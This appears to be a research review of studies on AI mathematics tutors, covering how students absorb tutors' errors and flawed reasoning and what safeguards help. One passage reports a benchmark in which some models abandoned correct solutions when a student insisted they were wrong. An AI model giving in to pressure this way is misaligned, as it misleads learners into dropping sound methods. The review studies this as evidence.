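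Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results are slightly more favorable to explanations. An explanation defending the answer raised the share of correct judgments from 54% to 58%, and the answers people accepted were most often wrong when they had seen no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks promising, but those who couldn't solve a problem were still not much better than chance at judging its answer.

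People can also trust a source too little. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to be corrected by it, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. The rate of such switches rose to more than 10%, though, when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. People's doubts are also often misplaced. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

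Making people more trusting or more suspicious doesn't solve this, because it changes how they treat good and bad advice alike. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. More detailed advice and explanations led to better decisions, but only because people accepted more advice of both kinds, and most of it was right. A tutor could improve a class's homework marks in the same way, while students also accepted more of its unsound working.

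## What happens to learning when an AI tutor makes mistakes?

Students often accept a tutor's mistakes, but that doesn't show how much the mistakes harm their learning. A student might accept a wrong step and forget it by the next day, or a later lesson might correct it. To measure the effect on learning, researchers have to compare people whose tutor makes mistakes with people whose tutor doesn't. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, made this comparison with 177 college students and adult learners.

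### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in a setting much like an online course. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. The researchers programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic, but for a control group it made no errors. Participants could also use an online textbook or a search engine. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

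*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a release from lead researcher Tiffany Li's university, describes a study in which learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in the control group. Missed errors also lowered learners' *self-efficacy*, their belief that they could do the work.

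These learners had more reason to check than most students, since the researchers had asked them to look for problems and offered them money for it. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner who knows little or has the wrong idea. Others were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later work on chatbot design, also mentions mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

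Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell more for women and for people who knew less about statistics beforehand. These comparisons split a group of 177 into small subgroups, so the differences between men and women and between language groups need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The result for prior knowledge is easier to believe because it fits the research on proofs and physics explanations. Li suggests that teachers might keep such a chatbot away from students who are new to a concept, and introduce it when they know the basics and are revising for a test.

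The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that it lacked full random assignment. Participants also chose what to ask, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions and so seen more errors. Li and colleagues used a statistical method designed to estimate cause and effect, and a gap of 30 points or more is hard to explain by such differences alone. But participants could use the chatbot while answering the practice problems, so some of the gap must come from learners who used a false statement on the spot, whether or not they would have remembered it a week later.

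The planted errors were also the kind that lead to wrong answers. Unsound working with a right answer might not have affected practice accuracy. Suppose a student asks a tutor for the average mark across two classes of 20 students, one averaging 60 and the other 80. The tutor adds the averages and halves the total to get 70, which is correct. If the student copies this method, she will get every practice problem right as long as the classes are the same size. But if one class has 10 students averaging 60 and the other has 30 averaging 80, she will still answer 70. The right answer is 75, because the 40 students have 3,000 marks between them. A study that measured only accuracy on problems with equal classes would not detect this harm.

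### The Turkish school trial

A test taken without the tutor measures learning better. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave such tests to nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

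The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. One group used only textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chat window with instructions that contained the problem and a request to help. The last group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Markers from outside the school graded the students' papers. In the table, the figure for each tutor is the textbook group's average mark plus that tutor's estimated effect.

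| Practised with | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% but made no detectable difference to exam marks. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better.

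GPT Base was weak at math by today's standards. For the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time, and used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake 8% of the time. These figures add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, so every response counted as having a wrong method also had a wrong answer. The researchers didn't report how many of the correct answers rested on unsound steps.

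### Misled or just copying?

GPT Base could have harmed learning by misleading students, or by letting them copy answers instead of working them out. GPT Tutor removed both dangers because it had the solutions and gave students only hints, so its better exam results don't show which change mattered. Separating the two effects would require testing a version that had the solutions and gave them out freely, and perhaps one that gave only hints but had to find the answers itself.

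Bastani and colleagues tried to separate them in another way, by comparing problems on which GPT Base was more and less reliable. On practice problems it always got right, their estimates imply that it raised marks by about 36 points over the textbook group. On practice problems where its method was always wrong, students with GPT Base scored about 9 points below the textbook group. But they found no clear sign that wrong methods carried over to the matching exam problems.

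They concluded that copying was the main cause. Students most often just asked GPT Base for the answer. Its arithmetic mistakes also hurt practice marks about as much as its wrong methods did, although high-school students reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic ones. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) say current AI systems are optimised to give instant, complete answers.

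Copying probably accounted for much of the harm, but the test was too imprecise to rule out harm from the errors. When GPT Base always solved a practice problem by a wrong method, students lost an estimated 3 or so points more on the matching exam problem than if it had made no errors. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5. The researchers measured GPT Base's reliability by questioning it themselves, but a student might have seen a better or worse reply than average. A rough measure like this tends to make a real effect look smaller.

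By the same estimates, students with GPT Base lost 3.5 points on exam problems whose practice versions it always solved correctly. Its wrong methods and arithmetic mistakes, weighted by how often each occurred, account for about 2 more points. The total is roughly the 5.4 points in the main result, so errors would be responsible for a little over a third of the harm. These estimates are imprecise, though, and the true share could be close to zero or more than half.

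If most students were copying, the trial is weak evidence about the effects of unsound working. A student who copies an answer without reading the steps can't learn a false rule from them. Conscientious students who study the solution are the most exposed, but averaging their results with everyone else's hides the effect on them. Today's models would also get far more of these problems right, which would remove most of the errors that Bastani and colleagues counted but give students even more reason to copy.

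### Trials in which AI tutors helped

Students can learn a lot from an AI tutor. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared a GPT-4 tutor with classes in a Harvard physics course. The 194 students studied two topics. For the first, half used the tutor at home and half attended a class built around problem-solving and discussion, and they swapped for the second. The typical student gained more than twice as much from the tutor's lesson as from the class, usually in less time. Earlier research had found this style of class more effective than ordinary lectures, so the tutor faced a demanding comparison.

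The course staff had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions, so GPT-4 didn't have to solve the physics problems itself. The result is good evidence for a carefully prepared tutor with sound worked solutions, but it can't show what students would learn if the same model had to write its own.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted replies to students. Expert human tutors checked every draft, revising it where necessary until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They left 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or altered only a character or two.

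Students who had help from the supervised model then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% of those who had human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, so the difference matters less than the finding that LearnLM's students did at least as well. A human had approved every reply these students read. Roughly a quarter of the drafts needed larger changes, some perhaps to tone, and the trial doesn't show what would have happened if students had received those drafts unedited.

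*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, by Pardos and Bhandari (2024), tested prepared help on 274 people in four areas of mathematics. People who got ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. The trial detected no difference between the gains from ChatGPT's help and those from help written by human tutors. Pardos and Bhandari suggest that a model could soon produce effective tutoring in any field where it scores highly on tests, since its worked solutions depend on answering correctly. But the algebra and inequality studies showed that a high score isn't enough to make a model's tutoring effective.

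### How much does an explanation matter?

A bad explanation may do less harm than it seems if students learn little from explanations. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested what explanations add. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three similar practice problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

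After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw an explanation of it, and a third got the same explanation plus a few sentences from a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, about any mistake they had made. The last group answered guiding questions from the model in a chat until they found the equation themselves or ran out of turns. The model's instructions included the correct equation and the prepared explanation.

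The guided group did best on harder versions of the practice problems, scoring 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups with explanations. That difference would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. With the model's guidance, they corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so they weren't looking for this result. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and it didn't extend to problems that went beyond what people had practised. Guided practice also took about 13 minutes instead of 7.

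Neither kind of explanation reliably worked better than showing the correct equation alone. People still rated feedback as more effective when it explained the answer, much as the Turkish students overrated what they had learned from GPT Tutor. If sound explanations add so little, learners might not lose much when the explanation is unsound. A beginner may skim the explanation, compare her answer with the correct one and work out the difference herself.

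This is only a weak reason to doubt the worst fears about unsound working. The correct answer in this experiment was an equation, which shows much of the method. Someone who wrote 2x + 2y = 500 can see from the correct answer, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, that she forgot the gate. An answer such as x = 5 gives no such clue, so a student who wants to know the method has to rely on the steps. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

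A false explanation may also be more memorable than a true one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's false physics video spread the idea of stored force, and the correct video did not reduce belief in it. Stored force is simple and matches everyday experience, as does the shortcut of adding two averages and halving the total. A student could ignore several careful explanations and still remember a shortcut like that.

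### What broader studies can detect

Trials in real classrooms are becoming more common. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 papers that could test the effects of AI on students or teachers, up from 20 in the hub's March review. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools; the March review had found none there. The reviewers warn against generalising the findings to American schools as a whole. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), the review found that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

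Many studies of AI tutors don't measure learning. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured how students did afterwards or whether they completed a task.

The measured effects of AI tutors in ordinary use have varied. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools and found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The typical student messaged the tutor on a third of the days they practised, and students used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Such light use limits both the benefit and the harm a tutor can do.

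Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. Among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins, those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. This comparison can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because keener students may have used it more. In the other study, which was randomised, 15 of 30 Maryland professors added an AI assistant to their courses, and their students became less engaged and got lower grades.

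In late November and early December 2026, findings from Cambridge also showed AI tutors doing less well than human ones. In a randomised experiment by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, 16- to 18-year-olds at an English sixth-form college worked on hard mathematics questions with a human tutor, an AI tutor or an internet search. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, quotes their conclusion that an AI tutor may keep students engaged without giving all the support a human can. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report of what seems to be the same experiment, says that the AI tool came from Khan Academy and that the researchers analysed answers from 149 students. Both kinds of tutor gave hints, not answers, but the human tutors did more to help students master difficult problems and feel less stressed.

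The other study, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, describes AI teaching as fast and "largely accurate", but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), apparently about this study, reports that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. A tutor can evidently be accurate and still teach less well than a person, so weaker learning isn't by itself a sign that the tutor's reasoning is unsound.

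A good average result doesn't show that a tutor's reasoning is sound either, because the average may barely change when some students learn a false rule. Suppose a tutor teaches the add-and-halve rule to a whole year group, a fifth of the students adopt it, and it makes them get one question wrong on a 40-question exam. The average mark falls by half a percentage point. If marks have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 0.025 standard deviations, less than half the smallest yearly effect in the Khanmigo trial. Even a large school trial would probably not detect the harm.

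### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of right answers with unsound steps. Li and colleagues planted errors that led to wrong answers. Bastani and colleagues counted wrong methods only where the answer was wrong too. The tutors in the most favourable trials had prepared solutions or human supervision. An experiment would have to keep the final answers correct and change only the steps.

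The two-class problem would suit this experiment. Researchers would give students a short pre-test and leave out anyone who could already combine averages correctly or who already added the two averages and halved the sum. They would then randomly divide the remaining students into four groups, and a tutor would take each group through the same number of problems.

| Group | Class sizes in practice | Working the tutor shows | Tutor's final answers |
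|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working | Equal | Divide all the marks by all the students | Right |
| Unsound working | Equal | Add the averages and halve | Right |
| No working | Equal | None | Right |
| Visible failure | Unequal | Add the averages and halve | Wrong |

Everyone would then solve a few practice problems with the tutor's help and check their answers against a key. The first three groups should do equally well if they follow the tutor or find the shortcut themselves, since both methods work for classes of equal size. Afterwards, all the students would take a test without the tutor, and another a week later. Both tests would include problems with equal and unequal classes. If a class of 10 averages 60 and a class of 30 averages 80, a student who understands the method will answer 75, and one who has learned the false rule will answer 70. The researchers should record how many wrong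 answers students give and what those answers are, and ask students to write down the rule they used.

The most important comparison is between the sound and unsound groups. If the unsound group answers 70 more often, the unsound working has taught some of its members a false rule. The group without working shows whether the explanation was responsible, since people who see only 60, 80 and 70 may well invent the same rule themselves. If that group answers 70 as often as the unsound group, the bad explanation was no worse than none, though still worse than a good one. The last group shows how much a wrong answer protects people from learning the false rule. Its members see the rule fail against the key, so they have a reason to question it that the unsound group lacks.

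An experiment like this needn't be large. If 20% of the sound group and 40% of the unsound group answer 70, a study with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 30% of the unsound group answer 70, the study would need about 290 people in each group for the same chance. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's false video produced a difference of about 30 points, so a study the size of Asher and colleagues' could detect a similar effect.

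The researchers would also have to avoid leaving anyone with a false rule. They could teach everyone the correct method after the final test, but a child would still spend a week believing something wrong. It would be better to use adult volunteers or an invented number system like Ben-Zeev's, which nobody needs outside the laboratory. Either choice would make the study less like school, where students want good marks and have other lessons to correct them.

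The first version would also overstate the harm from a typical tutor, because the unsound group would see the false rule in every solution. A real tutor might use it once and then use the correct method in the next nine solutions. A follow-up could vary how often the false rule appears, giving some students one unsound solution in ten and others five. It would show whether sound examples cancel out an occasional bad one, or whether students keep using the false rule because it is easier.

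## Does an AI tutor notice a student's flawed reasoning behind a right answer?

A student who learns a wrong rule from a tutor will probably use it in her next attempt, which gives the tutor a chance to correct her. If the rule leads to a wrong answer, an answer key is enough to expose it. If the answer is right, the tutor has to find the fault in her reasoning, and a tutor that relies mainly on the answer will approve the rule. Benny's answer key confirmed his wrong rules in the same way, but it covered only his answers, whereas a tutor that praises a student's explanation also tells her that her method is right.

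*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 to get 3, then making it negative because both numbers are negative. The answer of −3 is right, because subtracting −5 is the same as adding 5. But the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. The rule works only when the first number is further from zero, which is the case in half of all subtractions with two different negative numbers, and a student who is given only exercises of that kind will never see it fail.

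Some AI tutors never receive students' right answers, so they can't detect flawed reasoning behind them. In the Google and Eedi trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the platform offered help only to students who got the first question of a unit wrong. A student who got it right by using a wrong rule continued without tutoring from a human or an AI.

### Finding mistakes when the answer is wrong

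Earlier research tested an easier task, in which the student's answer was wrong too. For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,000 solutions to primary-school word problems. GPT-3.5, standing in for students, wrote the wrong solutions, and teachers marked the first faulty step in each. The researchers then asked several models whether each solution was correct and, if not, where it first went wrong.

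When GPT-3.5 was given a reference solution, its score for telling right solutions from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but its score for finding the faulty step rose only from 0.42 to 0.61. This is probably because the model can compare the student's final answer with the reference answer, and a mismatch shows that there is a mistake but not where it is. The comparison doesn't help detect flawed reasoning when the student's answer is right.

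Models have since become much better at finding the faulty step. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in some bridges. The researchers planted one error, such as a reversed sign, in an otherwise correct solution and asked whether the work was correct. Depending on the model, 90.4% to 100% of the replies rejected the work and named the first faulty step. But the planted errors all led to wrong answers, so checking the answer key would also have caught them.

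The same models varied much more when the work was correct and the student doubted it. The student insisted that there was a mistake and said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with the work. The worst model rejected half of the correct solutions to problems it had solved correctly itself, and the best rejected 1.6%. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test a neutral question about the same work, so the pressure may not explain every rejection. Still, a tutor that gives in could persuade a student to abandon a sound method.

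### The correct answer trap

Imran and Bulathwela tested whether models notice flawed reasoning behind right answers, using 20,964 student responses from Eedi. Each response answered one of 15 multiple-choice questions and explained the choice, in 16 words on average. In 343 of the responses (1.6%), the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. The paper calls a model's tendency to miss these cases the *correct answer trap*.

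Two questions produced 245 of the 343 cases (71%). The first, (−8) − (−5), produced 138, and the second, which asked for A in A/10 = 9/15, produced 107. On the second, some students subtracted 3 from 9 to get 6, which is the right answer. If the second fraction were 12/15, subtracting 3 would give 9, but the right answer would be 8. The paper also counts students who cross-multiply mechanically. They may not understand the method, but this is a different problem because cross-multiplying works for any pair of equal fractions.

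Procedural questions at first seemed far more likely than conceptual ones to hide flawed reasoning, but the difference disappeared without these two questions, both of which test a procedure. The numbers in a question evidently matter more than its type, and question writers can choose numbers that expose the wrong rules students commonly use.

The researchers tested five models. They had trained two small ones, T5 and BERT, on other responses to the same questions. The other three were general models that followed written instructions.

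| Model | Flawed reasoning detected behind right answers (61 cases) | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 57% | 5% |
| BERT | 54% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 45% |

The smallest Llama model detected as many cases of flawed reasoning as Gemini, but it also flagged nearly half of the students whose reasoning was sound. Because there were only 61 cases, Gemini's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 91%.

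Gemini's instructions also specifically mentioned right answers with wrong reasoning, which an ordinary tutor's instructions may not. With instructions from earlier research, its detection rate fell to 59%, about the same as T5's. A tutor whose developer never thought of this problem might therefore miss about two in five cases.

Letting Gemini think for longer didn't improve its average score across sound answers, wrong answers and flawed right answers, which fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. Different results on three of the 61 cases would be enough to cause this drop, so it is weak evidence that longer thinking does harm.

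Student explanations are short and often vague, so a model might miss a flaw for reasons unrelated to the answer. To test the effect of the answer itself, Imran and Bulathwela gave Gemini 400 faulty solutions to competition problems. A model had written the solutions, and people had marked them. Gemini found the fault in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong answer and 83% of those with a right one. Part of this gap may be because mistakes that leave the answer correct tend to be subtler.

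The researchers also estimated how much each word in a response had influenced a trained model's verdict. The words of the answer had 1.19 times as much influence as the words of the explanation in the cases the model missed, and 0.68 times as much in the cases it caught. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but the result fits the idea that the model had learned to treat a right answer as a sign of right reasoning.

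Models newer than Gemini 3 Flash probably do better, but they still make this kind of mistake, as Claude Fable 5 did when it marked solutions for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*.

A model can score high overall and still fail to notice flawed reasoning behind right answers. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a contest in which more than 1,850 teams built models to classify student explanations from Eedi, and the best scored above 0.948 out of 1. If flawed right answers make up 1.6% of responses, missing every one of them would lower a model's score by less than 0.02.

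### How many false alarms?

Because right answers with flawed reasoning are rare, even a fairly accurate model will raise more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose students submit 1,000 responses, of which 16 are right answers with flawed reasoning. Gemini, which detects 83.6% of such answers, would catch about 13. If the other 984 responses were all sound, it would wrongly flag 59 of them (6%), or about 4.4 false alarms for each correct detection. Imran and Bulathwela report 4.3, from the same calculation with the exact share of right answers that have flawed reasoning.

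But many of those 984 responses have wrong answers, which can be identified with the answer key alone. Only about 600 have right answers and sound reasoning. Gemini would wrongly flag 36 of those, or about 2.7 false flags for each correct one.

For a class of 30 students who each answer ten questions, that means about 15 flags, of which 4 are correct and 11 are false. On average, the model misses one flawed answer. The paper concludes that screening by a model alone is impractical at realistic class sizes. That seems right if the flags go straight to students, because 11 correct explanations would get a reply suggesting that something is wrong. The conclusion is less convincing if a teacher sees the flags first, since she could read 15 explanations of 16 words each in a few minutes.

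The burden would also be lighter if the model checked only questions where a wrong rule is likely to give the right answer. If (−8) − (−5) received an average share of the responses, about one in ten responses to it reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. At that rate, Gemini would raise fewer than one false alarm for every two true detections.

Imran and Bulathwela's follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), let models say that the explanation behind a right answer was too brief to judge, as a third option besides calling the reasoning clear or flawed. The models also had a mark scheme describing the expected method.

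| Model | Flawed reasoning detected (61 cases) | Flawed reasoning called too brief to judge | Sound reasoning called flawed | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, without the third option | 57% | – | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 18% | 8.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 11% | 18.0% | 8 |

Gemma, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, passed only 3 of the 61 flawed explanations as clear, but it raised about 8 false alarms for every flaw it detected. When the researchers took away the mark scheme, Gemma detected just as many flaws but wrongly flagged 25.4% of the sound explanations, up from 18%.

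BERT would have flagged about 51 right answers in the test, and 35 of them did have flawed reasoning. These figures don't fit the paper's argument that a simple yes-or-no classifier isn't viable "at any foreseeable accuracy". However, BERT missed 26 other right answers with flawed reasoning, and it had trained on responses to the same 15 questions, whereas a tutor has to deal with new ones.

All these figures depend on how common flawed right answers are. Imran and Bulathwela expect them to be rarer in ordinary classrooms, which would make the false alarms worse. But they could also be more common there, because Eedi's teachers write questions so that each misconception leads to a particular wrong option, and ordinary exercises may not be written as carefully.

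Real explanations are also messier than the ones in these tests. *Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained raters labelled the full Eedi collection of more than 52,000 explanations, some of them machine paraphrases. They judged 41% correct and found signs of a misconception in 27%. The remaining third fitted neither description, and Imran and Bulathwela's three categories seem to leave them out.

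A false alarm does much less harm if the tutor responds to a suspected flaw with just a follow-up question. Imran and Bulathwela consider such questions good practice for any student, but they haven't yet tried theirs with students. One of the human tutors in the Google and Eedi trial said that when LearnLM tried to dig deeper into a right answer, the typical child replied, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

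### Judging each step of a proof

A tutor can't judge a logic proof by its final answer, because the student is given the conclusion and has to find valid steps that lead to it. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, took 32 proof problems from a university tutoring system and mapped every valid step in each. They classed a step as the best available, valid but roundabout, or wrong. A step also counted as wrong if the student reached a valid line but gave the wrong rule for it.

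Seven models each simulated a student at 516 points in these proofs, then gave feedback on their own steps under three conditions, producing 10,836 pairs of a step and its feedback. The models scored between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1 at recognising the best steps, but did much worse on the others.

| Model | Roundabout but valid steps called wrong | Wrong steps called valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
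| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

The models that seldom rejected valid steps also accepted most of the wrong ones, while Llama rejected most of the wrong steps but often rejected valid ones too. A model can look tolerant or strict without being very good at telling valid steps from wrong ones.

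In one example, the student started from the statement "it is not true that G is false and B is true" and concluded that G and B are both true. That doesn't follow, because the statement also holds if G is true and B is false. The feedback began, "Great job applying double negation here!" In another condition, the model reviewed this feedback with access to the correct step and the rule behind it. Its new reply suggested a different rule but did not point out that the conclusion was wrong.

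Giving the model more information generally made almost no difference to its accuracy. In one condition the model saw only the expert's next line, in another it also saw the expert's reasons, and in the last it saw both plus the feedback from the first condition. The choice of model explained over 95% of the variation in accuracy, and the condition less than 1%. This fits the mark-scheme result. A reference solution helps a model recognise work that resembles it, but seems to do little to help it find the flaw in a different line of reasoning.

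These rates may be worse than a current tutor's. The seven models are no longer the best available, and each judged its own steps, so it had to recognise mistakes it had just made. Yasir and colleagues don't report separately on steps with a right result but a wrong rule, the closest match to a student's right answer with flawed reasoning.

### Do human teachers do better?

A right answer can mislead teachers too. Cunningham and Cook (2020), in *Exploring Preservice Teachers’ Assessment of Students’ Understanding of Mathematics*, asked 25 trainee primary teachers to mark two invented student answers to a problem about a growing pattern of boxes. The nth figure has a row of n boxes and a column of n boxes that share a corner box, so it has 2n − 1 boxes. One student explained this correctly but wrote 2n + 1. The other wrote 2n − 1 but gave an explanation that fitted only the second figure.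 Sixteen of the 25 trainees gave the higher mark to the student with the correct formula.

At least one trainee had noticed the problem. She wrote that the explanation covered only one figure, but still gave it 5 out of 5. After the trainees worked in groups to decide how many points each combination of answer and explanation deserved, she lowered the mark to 2, and only 8 of the 25 still preferred the right answer with the poor explanation. The marks therefore reflect what the trainees thought deserved credit as well as what they noticed. A model's marks could also reflect both if its instructions don't mention the value of sound reasoning.

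Cunningham and Cook give the example of two students who simplify 16/64 to 1/4. One writes only the answer, and the other also shows that she struck out the sixes. If the second student gets the lower mark, she learns that it is safer to hide her working. A tutor that questions every doubtful explanation could teach students the same lesson, and it would then have even less evidence of how they reason.

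Trainee teachers also reject correct work. In *Towards Understanding the Error Analysis Thinking of Prospective Mathematics Teachers* (Paulovics and Csapodi, 2025), 39 second-year trainees judging solutions to counting problems rejected 57.1% of the correct ones, far more than the 6% of sound explanations that Gemini flagged. When the trainees tried to identify an error in the incorrect solutions, they were right only 44% of the time. The comparison with Gemini is unfair to them because counting problems are notoriously tricky, and they were also far from being experienced teachers.

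People do better with training and a detailed guide. The raters of the Eedi explanations, most of whom had taught or tutored mathematics, used a separate guide for each question and practised at length before starting. Pairs of raters judging the same explanations had agreement scores of 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the question, where 1 is perfect. This agreement is good but imperfect, so some of a model's "errors" on these data may be cases where another trained person would have agreed with the model. A fair comparison would give practising teachers and current models the same unlabelled explanations and the same time for each.

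A teacher who spots the flaw can respond well by leading the student to a counterexample. Okumus, Vondrová and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-service mathematics teachers’ handling of a pupil’s incorrect reasoning*, asked 52 Czech trainee teachers to script the continuation of a lesson in which a pupil had reached a right answer by incorrect reasoning. In many of the scripts, the teacher led the pupils to a counterexample. For the student who subtracts and makes the result negative, (−5) − (−8) would work because the correct answer is positive.

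## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

A tutor may well miss a wrong rule once a student has learned it, so it is best to catch the rule in the tutor's own working, before the student reads it. The most dependable method, and the oldest, is to have someone who knows the subject write out the solutions in advance for the tutor to explain.

### Solutions written by experts

A tutor needs the worked steps as well as the answers, because a tutor given only x = 5 for the bracket problem can make a second mistake that brings it back to 5. If it also has the line 5 − 2x + 6 = 1, a draft with −6 instead of +6 contradicts the solution. The Harvard physics tutor and GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial both had full solutions, but neither trial tested a version with only the answers, so they don't show how much the written steps contributed.

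The main drawback is time. According to *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, writing the hints for one problem and entering the problem into a simple tutoring program takes 11 to 25 minutes. A course with 1,000 problems would need about 180 to 420 hours, or roughly five to ten weeks of full-time work. Schools teaching the same course could share this work.

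A written solution covers only the method its author used. If the author solved 3(2x − 5) = 9 by expanding the bracket, and a student divides both sides by 3 first, the tutor has to judge 2x − 5 = 3 without help from the solution. The tutor also has no help when a student asks a question nobody prepared for.

In a stricter arrangement, an intelligent tutoring system handles the steps and the language model only words the explanations. When a student turns 3(2x − 5) = 9 into 6x − 5 = 9, the tutoring system recognises the misconception, and the model only has to explain that the 5 must also be multiplied by 3. The tutoring system can insert the equations, so the model can't alter them. But the model could still give a false reason, such as "every number in the equation has to be multiplied by 3". A student who believed that would also multiply the 9 and write 6x − 15 = 27.

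The same paper reports that authoring tools have cut the work of building such systems from 200–300 hours to 50–100 hours for each hour of teaching. That much work may be justified for school algebra, which huge numbers of pupils learn from similar syllabuses, but it makes little sense for an optional university course with 20 students.

### Comparing repeated solutions

A developer who can't afford expert solutions can ask the model to solve each problem several times and keep the most common answer, a technique called *self-consistency*. Pardos and Bhandari tried this with an early version of ChatGPT. They first collected one solution to each of 75 problems, and reviewers rejected 32% of the solutions. They then collected ten solutions per problem and kept the most common final answer, breaking ties at random.

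| Subject | Errors with one solution | Errors after a vote among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

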